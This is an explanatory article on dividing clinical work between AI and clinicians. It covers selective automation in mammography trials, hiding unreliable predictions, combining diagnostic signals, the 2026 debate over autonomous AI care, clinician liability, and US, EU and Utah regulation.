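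If a person has to make every decision, the prediction is more useful, and it can be simple. People who saw one of three possible probabilities did as well as people who saw the exact figure.

In an August 2026 revision, the researchers made estimates for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was right on 86.4% of statements when it could search the web. They estimated that people should still decide 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but that this would improve on the AI alone by only about 0.4 points. People were only slightly better than the AI on most of the statements left to them.

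### How far this applies to clinicians

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption typically fails when a person's evidence and the AI's are dependent. Amin and colleagues draw attention to the same assumption because they study dependent evidence.

In an extreme example, a doctor reads scans exactly as the AI does, and the software shows a 50% probability of disease for every scan in a batch. The AI may have given each scan a probability of 50%. It may instead have given half the scans 100% and the other half 0%, with the software showing only the average. The doctor would be right half the time in the first case and every time in the second, despite seeing the same number.

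In the fact-checking experiment, the correlation between people's assessments and the AI's was only 0.13 to 0.20 among statements with the same true answer. The assumption was nearly correct, so each policy's predicted accuracy was within 1.6 points of its measured accuracy. A radiologist and an image classifier look at the same image, so their assessments are probably much more correlated. A hospital could still compare how often its doctors and the AI are right at each level of the AI's confidence, but it would have to test any new arrangement directly instead of calculating its accuracy from an old one.

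The cut-offs don't carry over either, because they treat false positives and false negatives as equally bad. Few patients would want an AI to call a scan normal when the chance of cancer was 30%. Clinicians may also have contextual information, which Agarwal and colleagues' radiology study gave as a reason full automation may not be best.

The results of both experiments do indicate that once the AI decides its high-confidence cases, showing clinicians its low-confidence predictions is unlikely to help much. In radiology, seeing those predictions made clinicians' readings worse.

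### Hiding unreliable predictions

Calculations like these usually assume that clinicians who don't see a prediction will decide as if the AI didn't exist. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 US clinicians, using cases like those in Jabbour's earlier trial of biased AI. Each clinician judged three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI scored each of three possible conditions separately.

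About half of the clinicians saw every score. For the others, the software hid the scores likely to mislead them and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. They could still see the AI's other scores for the same patient.

The researchers chose which scores to hide, picking 28 on which the AI was right only about 10% of the time. The trial therefore shows the effect of hiding predictions when the bad ones are identified almost exactly. A real system would have to rely on something like the AI's confidence, so it would hide some good predictions and show some bad ones.

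| On the 28 unreliable predictions | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Patients without the condition who were diagnosed with it | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Patients with the condition whose diagnosis was missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Hiding the predictions restored most of the lost accuracy and eliminated the extra false diagnoses. But clinicians missed more conditions than they had without AI (46% versus 39%), though this difference could be due to chance. They also left out needed treatments 35% more often, a difference that was statistically clear.

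One explanation is that clinicians took a missing AI score to mean that the condition was absent, although they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. The British mammogram readers who missed cancers the AI hadn't marked may have made the same mistake. Another explanation is that the scores still on the screen drew clinicians' attention to the other two conditions. That can't happen if the clinician sees no AI scores for a patient, so dividing work by patient may be safer than hiding one score out of three, but the trial didn't compare the two approaches.

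### Sorting mammograms

Breast screening is well suited to selective automation. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* notes that more than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, so radiologists spend most of their reading time on normal images.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

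*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader. That makes an average of 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, or 45% fewer, which is close to the 44.2% reduction in workload that *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports.

Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The results cover interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

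| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The breast cancer screening trial was designed to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, and it showed this. It didn't establish that AI lowers the rate, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Even so, Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", and AusDoc's headline credits AI with a 12% cut.

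Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. On these figures, most of the additional cancers would not have been found within two years without AI. Finding them a screening round earlier may have helped some women, while others may have been overdiagnosed. The higher sensitivity can't be used to distinguish these outcomes, because sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening found, 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), and overdiagnosed cancers raise it too. It is somewhat reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless.

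In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. A Spanish trial with 31,301 women tested selective automation instead. Under the AI strategy, according to France's Institut national du cancer, mammograms the AI rated as low risk counted as normal without any radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. All the women also had standard double reading, so the researchers could compare the two strategies on the same mammograms.

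The AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the strategy found 15% more cancers but recalled nearly 15% more women for further tests. The share of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the same, so more healthy women would also be recalled. In the MASAI trial, false positives did not increase significantly.

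Another way to divide the work is to replace one of the two radiologists with the AI for every mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a trial of this, ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (0% to 9%). The AI alone found 2% fewer than two radiologists, a difference that could be due to chance. Replacing one radiologist saves less work than automating the low-risk mammograms, but the other radiologist still sees every image.

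Sorting also means a radiologist should expect to find cancer more often in the remaining cases. Suppose 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, and the AI clears 6,600 women, of whom 2 have cancer. The other 3,400 include 58 with cancer, so the pre-test probability for each woman the radiologist sees is 1.7% instead of 0.6%. A radiologist who doesn't allow for this will dismiss some shadows that now justify another test.

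### Presenting several signals at once

Clinicians will often have several overlapping signals for the cases they still decide, and they may count the same evidence twice, as the Danish physicians did. The software could prevent this by merging all the signals into one figure. Huang and colleagues also suggest the alternative of showing doctors only information they don't already have.

Suppose a woman has a 30% probability of infection. As in the second part of the experiment, a positive AI result has a likelihood ratio of 2, a positive dipstick has a ratio of 1.4, and the AI result already takes full account of the dipstick. The correct probability after a positive AI result is then 46%.

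| What the doctor sees | What the doctor multiplies the odds by | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| The AI result and the dipstick | 2 × 1.4 | 55% |
| One merged result | 2 | 46% |
| The dipstick and what the AI adds to it | 1.4 × 1.43 | 46% |

Both designs give the right answer even if the doctor treats everything on the screen as independent. They fail in different circumstances.

A doctor who sees only a merged figure, such as Mrs O's 7% risk of bowel cancer, can't tell that the software ignored her hip operation. Huang and colleagues add that merging departs from current practice and works against efforts to make AI explainable. They mention a 2019 British trial in which women could get antibiotics with no doctor involved, through a smartphone app that used their symptoms and a dipstick result. Nobody evaluated the quality of the prescriptions or the patients' health afterwards.

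Showing only new information keeps the doctor's own evidence visible, but the software has to account for what the doctor already knows. A doctor who hadn't looked at the dipstick would multiply the odds by only 1.43 and arrive at 38%. A GP who has treated a woman for 20 years also knows far more about her than a substitute does, so the same message would not be right for both. Huang and colleagues think this design would depend on good explanations and training.

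Merging therefore seems better for facts in the record, because the software can track which ones it has used. It could list these facts next to the figure, without repeating each result, so that a doctor could notice if an operation was missing. No one has tested whether doctors would still count the listed facts twice.

Alternatively, the doctor could enter an estimate and the software could combine it with the AI's. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky left this out of their designs because people might exaggerate their estimates to influence the result.

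Because the physicians treated positive and negative AI results as equally strong evidence, Huang and colleagues also suggest choosing a cut-off that makes sensitivity and specificity equal, so that the two results would be equally strong. But if moving the cut-off lowered sensitivity from 80% to 70% while raising specificity from 60% to 70%, the tool would miss 30 of every 100 infections instead of 20. It might be better to keep the original cut-off and teach doctors that a negative result is stronger evidence than a positive one.

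### Drawbacks of dividing the cases

Selective automation relies on the AI's confidence, which can be wrong for particular groups of patients. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on AI models that interpret medical images and text, cites evidence that handing over uncertain cases to clinicians can harm patients with under-represented conditions, even when the AI's confidence looks accurate on average. It also warns that statistical guarantees about an AI's errors are weaker when the patients differ from those used to set it up.

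Suppose that 20 of the 600 scans the AI classifies with high confidence show a condition that was rare in its training data, and the AI gets 8 of them wrong. It gets only 4 of the other 580 wrong, so it is right on 98% of the 600. Clinicians who are right 93% of the time would make one or two errors on those 20 scans. If the hospital then takes over a clinic that treats this condition, and 200 of the 600 high-confidence scans show it, the AI will make about 83 errors at the same error rates, compared with 42 for clinicians.

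The hospital might not notice for a long time, because no clinician looks at the scans the AI is confident about. It could check by having clinicians read a random 5% of them. Those 30 scans would contain about four of the 83 errors, enough to raise suspicion fairly soon. But they would contain, on average, fewer than one of the original 12 errors, so the check could easily miss the problem while few patients had the condition.

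Clinicians are also left with the harder cases. If 600 of 1,000 scans are easy and take two minutes each, and the other 400 take six minutes each, giving the AI the easy ones removes 60% of the scans but only a third of the reading time (20 of 60 hours). A reduction in the number of readings, like the one in MASAI, may therefore overstate how much time radiologists save. The remaining work is also more tiring because there are fewer simple scans between the difficult ones.

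Reading easy scans also teaches trainees what a normal lung or breast looks like, and experienced clinicians might lose skill without that practice. In the example with 1,000 scans, dividing the cases gave 30 more correct answers than the clinicians alone. That gain would disappear if the clinicians' accuracy on the 400 unsure scans fell from 85% to 77.5%. The random check would give clinicians some easy scans, but only 30 instead of 600.

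## Whether a clinician should keep the final decision

A clinician keeps the final decision if they can accept or reject the AI's answer for a particular patient before anyone acts on it. A hospital that lets its AI decide the cases where the AI is confident has taken the final decision on those patients away from its clinicians. In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, published an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* called *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They argued that patients may soon do better if clinicians give up the final decision in some of their work. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic built around AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and in OpenAI.

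Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) gives the fullest account of the essay. Its argument can be laid out like this:

1. AI alone does better than physicians alone at five tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease.
2. Where AI alone is better, adding a physician makes the result worse.
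3. Results from simulated cases will hold for real patients.
4. Nothing else that physicians add by staying in control makes up for the loss.
5. So AI alone will give better care at these tasks.

Emanuel and his co-authors conclude with a forecast that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" kinds of clinical work by 2030. Emanuel (2026) repeated the date in September in *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030*.

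### Is AI better at the five tasks?

In 159 consultations with simulated patients, physician raters judged that Google's AMIE drew out the patient's complaint well 97% of the time and that physicians did so 50% of the time. Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases and primary care physicians in 37%. OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult cases, while 20 internists, tested on 302 of those cases, did so in 15.9%.

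The example closest to ordinary care is a 2023 randomised trial in people with type 2 diabetes. Those who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those whose physicians adjusted it. Some of this difference may come from availability, since software can check on a patient every day and a clinic usually can't. The patient benefits whatever the reason, but a doctor with more time might have narrowed the difference.

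A pooled analysis of 83 studies found no clear advantage for AI. Emanuel and his co-authors reply that 80 of the 83 used older versions of ChatGPT, and that researchers often test a model without instructions suited to the task. This reply is reasonable, because a newer model may succeed where an older one failed, and the reverse is rare. They also concede that a few studies since 2024 found that physicians did as well as AI or better, for example at diagnosing an intermittent irregular heartbeat and handling atypical cases.

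They make one large exception for radiology, where they think physicians and AI work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. This is consistent with their argument, which applies only where AI is better, but it is awkward because radiology has most of the authorised AI devices and some of the largest trials on real patients. Images may be harder for AI than text, or AI's lead in other fields may shrink once researchers test it as thoroughly there.

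### Does a physician make a better AI worse?

The main evidence for the second premise is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people using AI did worse than AI alone when the AI was better than the people. Medical Economics also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that found no advantage for teams over AI alone. The essay attributes this to deskilling and to algorithm aversion, which about 75% of studies on the subject report.

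Emanuel told Southwick (2026) in *Ezekiel Emanuel* that as AI improves, a doctor's correction becomes more likely to be a mistake. For example, if a doctor consistently catches half of an AI's errors and wrongly overrides 1% of its correct answers, the share of overrides that are wrong rises as the AI makes fewer errors.

| AI's accuracy | Errors the doctor corrects | Errors the doctor introduces | Net change in correct decisions |
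|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5,000 | 900 | +4,100 |
| 99% | 500 | 990 | −490 |
| 99.9% | 50 | 999 | −949 |

This doctor is equally careful in all three rows, and review stops reducing the number of errors once the AI is about 98% accurate. But the table treats all errors as equally harmful. At 99%, review would still be worthwhile if the errors the doctor caught were on average more than twice as harmful as those the doctor introduced. At 99.9%, they would have to be about 20 times as harmful. A doctor might meet that standard by intervening only to stop something dangerous, but not by adjusting every plan to suit personal preference.

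A second objection is that these studies measured people who were new to the tools. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, notes that many participants had never used an advanced generative AI system. The article acknowledges that the new results contradict a long-held assumption in medical informatics, that a person with a computer will outperform either one alone. But it still lists retraining as a possible response, along with changing what humans do or replacing them. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, a better-designed tool brought doctors close to the AI's own score, which is a reason not to rule out retraining.

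The essay argues that AI will perform increasingly well relative to doctors, because it keeps improving while they lose practice. It cites chess as a precedent, where the program Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 and AI alone had overtaken even the best teams of humans and computers by 2017. However, a doctor may know things about a patient that nobody recorded, whereas both players in a chess game see the whole board.

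The second premise also requires the AI to be better at the particular kind of case. Clinicians may still do better where the AI's predictions are uncertain, so the premise, even if true, supports handing over certain kinds of case rather than a whole task.

### From simulated patients to real ones

The physician Robert Wachter agrees that AI will often beat doctors when given a curated set of facts, but he has questioned whether it can collect those facts. He cited an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described a case to it than when it read the written version, and he argued that patients usually don't know which details matter. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, published in September 2026, he gave Emanuel and Baker-Butler space to respond to these doubts.

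Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the laypeople in that study were describing someone else's case. One of them described the worst headache of a person's life as a "bad headache", which a real patient would have put more strongly. Emanuel and Baker-Butler also cite Zeltzer's study of 461 real visits, in which an AI questioned patients in an online chat and recommended treatment. Physicians then saw the same patients, with access to the AI's recommendations, and made worse recommendations than the AI.

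The reply handles the headache better than it handles patients who play down their symptoms, as the man with the nodule might. Zeltzer's study is stronger evidence because the patients were real and the AI collected the facts itself. But a physician still saw every patient, and the study compared recommendations rather than what would have happened if patients had followed the AI's advice. Wachter himself expects AI to learn to extract the essentials from a messy case, so the two sides disagree here mainly about when it will be able to.

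Better recommendations may also fail to improve patients' health. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji notes that decades of efforts to improve hospitals often raised measured scores without helping patients. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where a language model improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed just as often. Emanuel could answer that the clinicians weakened the effect of the model's advice, since the trial tested AI assisting clinicians rather than acting alone. Confirming this would require a trial of AI alone.

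The cardiologist Eric Topol called the claim "unproven" for the same reason, and Emanuel largely accepts the criticism. Emanuel told Southwick that few of the studies took place in real clinics, which he blames on the lack of rules for approval, liability and payment. Regulators are waiting for evidence that researchers can't gather without permission. Khosla, in *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, wants to break this deadlock by experimenting with care in which the AI is in control.

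Emanuel and Baker-Butler compare keeping doctors in charge to preferring human drivers with safety features over Waymo's driverless cars, which they say would kill fewer people. But driverless cars have a record on public roads that anyone can compare with that of human drivers, and medicine lacks an equivalent. Emanuel concedes that researchers don't even know how often doctors misdiagnose, so there is no good baseline for judging an autonomous AI.

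### What else the doctor does

Wachter's doorman comes from a familiar business story in which a hotel replaces its doorman with an automatic door and only then discovers that he also greeted guests, hailed taxis and kept an eye on strangers. Doctors may also do work that nobody will notice until they stop doing it.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler reject the comparison between clinicians and doormen because clinicians' mistakes can kill people. They cite estimates that US doctors make a wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year, and that 15% to 35% of older people living outside institutions are prescribed drugs unsuitable for their age. These estimates show that there is a lot to gain, but not how many of the errors an AI would avoid or how many new ones it would make.

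People most often say they would miss human contact. Prasad, discussing cancer care, replies that an oncologist might spend 5% of the week in long conversations about the end of life, and that a nurse or a palliative care doctor could have many of them. He imagines AI combined with a local nurse chosen for bedside manner. Someone can comfort a patient without choosing the chemotherapy, so the need for comfort is a reason to keep people in medicine but not to give them the final decision.

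Other contributions by the doctor are harder to separate from the decision. The doctor may know a fact the AI wasn't given, or may have found out what this patient would give up for a longer life. Emanuel also accepts that hospitals need doctors who can work without AI when a cyberattack or power cut shuts down the computers. Hospitals can't hire such doctors at short notice, and doctors will lose their skill at making decisions if they never practise it.

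### The medical profession's answer

The two largest US physicians' organizations in this debate want AI to support doctors. *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care* (Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues, 2024) sets out the American College of Physicians' position that AI should "complement and not supplant" clinicians' reasoning and decisions. The College prefers the term "augmented intelligence" and wants developers to be accountable for how their models perform.

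The American Medical Association (AMA) published its own framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), in the same week as the *JAMA* essay. It lists five lasting responsibilities of physicians, including human connection and clinical judgement. Under the framework, physicians remain responsible for integrating the evidence, balancing risks and fitting the decision to the patient's goals, because patients will rely on them for "synthesis, discernment, and accountability". John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them.

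The framework lists synthesis and accountability together, but each needs its own justification. The claim that physicians combine evidence better than AI can be tested, and on written cases they now usually do not. Accuracy tests cannot show who should be accountable for a decision. The framework is also less absolute than Whyte, since it expects physicians to help determine which tasks technology can safely take on.

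### The thyroid nodule

The medical profession wants a clinician to review every AI output before anyone uses it, an arrangement known as having a clinician in the loop. In *Clinician in the loop* (*The BMJ*, 2026), Toro-Tobon doubts that this protects patients. In his example, an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees what looks like a benign cyst, but an AI flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag may lead to an unnecessary biopsy and perhaps unnecessary treatment. Overriding it means writing a justification and reassuring the patient, and if the AI turns out to be right, the patient is diagnosed late and the doctor may be sued.

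Suppose the endocrinologist puts the chance of cancer at 2%, and the flag has a likelihood ratio of 5 after allowing for what the doctor has already seen. The flag raises the probability to about 9%. If, for this patient, an unnecessary biopsy has a harm of 3 and finding a cancer now has a benefit of 17, the threshold for a biopsy is 3 / (3 + 17), or 15%. The probability is below that threshold, so the patient shouldn't have a biopsy.

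The doctor also has a personal stake in the decision. Missing a cancer after overriding a flag would harm the doctor by the equivalent of 40 on the same scale, while an unnecessary biopsy would not harm the doctor at all. A doctor who counts this harm would set the threshold at 3 / (3 + 17 + 40), or 5%, and so would go ahead with the biopsy at 9%. Leaving the final decision to the doctor has made it worse for the patient, because the doctor will have to answer for it, even though neither the evidence nor the patient's values have changed.

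Toro-Tobon argues that leaving the final decision to clinicians moves responsibility for the AI's safety from its developers to doctors who are already short of time. HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026) summarises a viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues, which similarly describes much human oversight as "symbolic rather than substantive" because time pressure and automation bias reduce it to quick approvals. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar Price expects better training to help with some of these problems, but not with automation bias or workload.

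These critics agree with Emanuel that the human check often fails. Emanuel sees this as a reason to take the doctor out of the decision, while Toro-Tobon argues that it is a reason not to rely on the doctor to make an unsafe product safe.

### How liability falls on the clinician

To win a negligence case, a patient generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below what a competent colleague would have given, and that this caused the harm. The same test applies when the doctor uses AI. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation can be liable if a competent colleague would have seen the mistake. If the doctor rejects a correct recommendation, the patient's lawyer can find it in the record and use it as evidence.

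In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors in an invented lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved. That rose to 73% when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had dismissed it. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% sided with the patient, which was not clearly lower than with no AI. Telling jurors how often the AI raised false alarms made them more forgiving of the radiologist.

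The jurors read a short description and didn't hear lawyers or deliberate together, so a real trial could go differently. The experiment also covered only missed disease, and lawsuits over needless biopsies that an AI had recommended would push doctors toward fewer biopsies. But if doctors expect juries to behave as these jurors did, the endocrinologist's extra 40 reflects a reasonable fear of being sued.

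British clinicians seem to expect to be held liable when a decision made with AI goes wrong. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports on simulated consultations about diabetes and childbirth in which clinicians used six versions of an AI tool with actors as patients. The clinicians and actors all agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. Lawton and colleagues call such a clinician a "liability sink", by analogy with the heat sink that draws heat from a component. The clinician absorbs the blame for an error even though the developer and the hospital made many of the choices that led to it. The agreement is evidence of what people believe about the law, not of how courts rule, but the belief is enough to change what doctors do.

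### Answering for what nobody can check

In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recounts a conversation in which the law professor Michelle Mello raised the question of fairness. If an AI has been right the last 20 times and the physician has learned to trust it, is it fair that the physician is the one who gets sued when it goes wrong?

Twenty correct answers in a row are weaker evidence of an AI's accuracy than they seem, because an AI that is wrong 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of producing them. A physician who stopped checking at that point would be careless. But if the AI is wrong only once in 1,000 cases, a physician who checks every case in full will find almost no errors for years, and a hospital that bought the AI to save time won't allow that anyway.

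It seems unfair to blame someone for an error they had no real chance of preventing. Duke Health's *Comment* describes a more exact proposal by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who name four conditions for oversight to work: the clinician knows the system, has time to assess its output, has the authority to challenge it and is able to intervene in practice. The endocrinologist can challenge the AI, intervene and look at the same ultrasound image, but may not know how often the AI mistakes a cyst for a cancer. A GP who has to approve 40 AI-written treatment plans in an afternoon may have the authority to challenge them but meet none of the other conditions.

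Doctors already answer for decisions based on results they can't check, such as blood tests. The laboratory is at fault if it mixes up two samples, and the GP is at fault if they ignore a clearly abnormal result. A similar division of responsibility would suit AI. The developer would answer for the accuracy it advertised, the hospital for testing the AI on its own patients, and the doctor for adding information the AI didn't have and asking what the patient wants. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) observes that much of this oversight currently falls to the individual clinician.

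### Responsibility as a reason of its own

The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman accept that AI may become the better diagnostician but still want a doctor to decide. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they see the clinician's lasting role as accountability, which means owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the result. They give two main reasons. First, good care often departs from the technically correct answer because real patients differ from those in trials, and someone must answer for the departure. Second, a person who has something to lose and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from a system that doesn't.

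The second reason, that the clinician has something to lose, is weaker than it sounds, because having something to lose pushed the endocrinologist into an unnecessary biopsy. A stake improves decisions only if what is bad for the doctor is also bad for the patient, which is often not the case when the doctor fears a lawsuit. Expecting to see the patient again is a better kind of stake, though fewer patients now have a regular doctor.

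People and organisations can also answer for decisions they didn't make. A company can pay compensation, explain what went wrong and withdraw a product. The head of a laboratory answers for thousands of results without looking at them. Suppose errors would harm 20 of a clinic's 10,000 patients if the AI decided alone and 30 if doctors had the final say. Giving doctors the final say would then harm ten more people so that a doctor could answer for each case, when the company or the clinic could have answered for the 20. Some patients may prefer that, and Emanuel himself says that people forgive a death caused by a human more readily than one caused by a machine. But anyone who defends the doctor's final say on grounds of responsibility has to explain why it justifies the additional harm.

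Parsons and Rodman's strongest point may be that ownership is real only when the clinician "still reasons about the decision". By that standard, a doctor who clicks "approve" on a plan without thinking it through is not accountable in the sense they care about, even if legally responsible. Their argument therefore counts against much of the oversight that hospitals now have, as well as against autonomous AI. It works best for choices like whether the man with the nodule should have an operation, where he and his doctor have to settle which risk he would rather take. It works less well for adjusting an insulin dose towards an agreed target, where the clinician has little left to decide.

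### The rules at the end of 2026

Under a 2016 US statute, software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The rule assumes that a clinician who can review the reasons will do so, which is the assumption that the experiments on over-reliance give most reason to doubt.

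The FDA has not yet settled on an approach to generative AI that acts more independently. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper that, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), grades each function by how autonomously it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Tools that patients use directly might need stricter controls, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. The FDA also suggests assessing an AI's competence before approval, using a process loosely modelled on how physicians train and qualify. The discussion paper is not binding, and Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that it is neither draft nor final guidance and consists largely of 26 questions. Answers were due by 19 October, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper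 on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act goes further, though its duties don't yet bind device makers. Makers of high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias and disregard or reverse its output. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority. These requirements come close to van de Sande's four conditions, except that the Act doesn't guarantee time for oversight. It also doesn't require a clinician to approve every output. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone that by a year.

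In January 2026, Utah agreed to let an AI made by the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The programme covers about 190 common drugs and excludes riskier groups such as addictive painkillers. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the AI can renew by itself. The company carries malpractice insurance for the AI, so someone other than a doctor can be sued. In August, Axios still described autonomous care in Utah as about to take off without much regulation.

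Prescription renewals are a sensible place to start, because a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and the main question is whether anything has changed. The hard cases are the few patients who should stop taking the drug, such as someone whose kidneys have begun to fail since the last prescription. Reviewing 250 renewals is a weak test of how those cases are handled. Even if the physicians found no mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%, or 120 patients in every 10,000.
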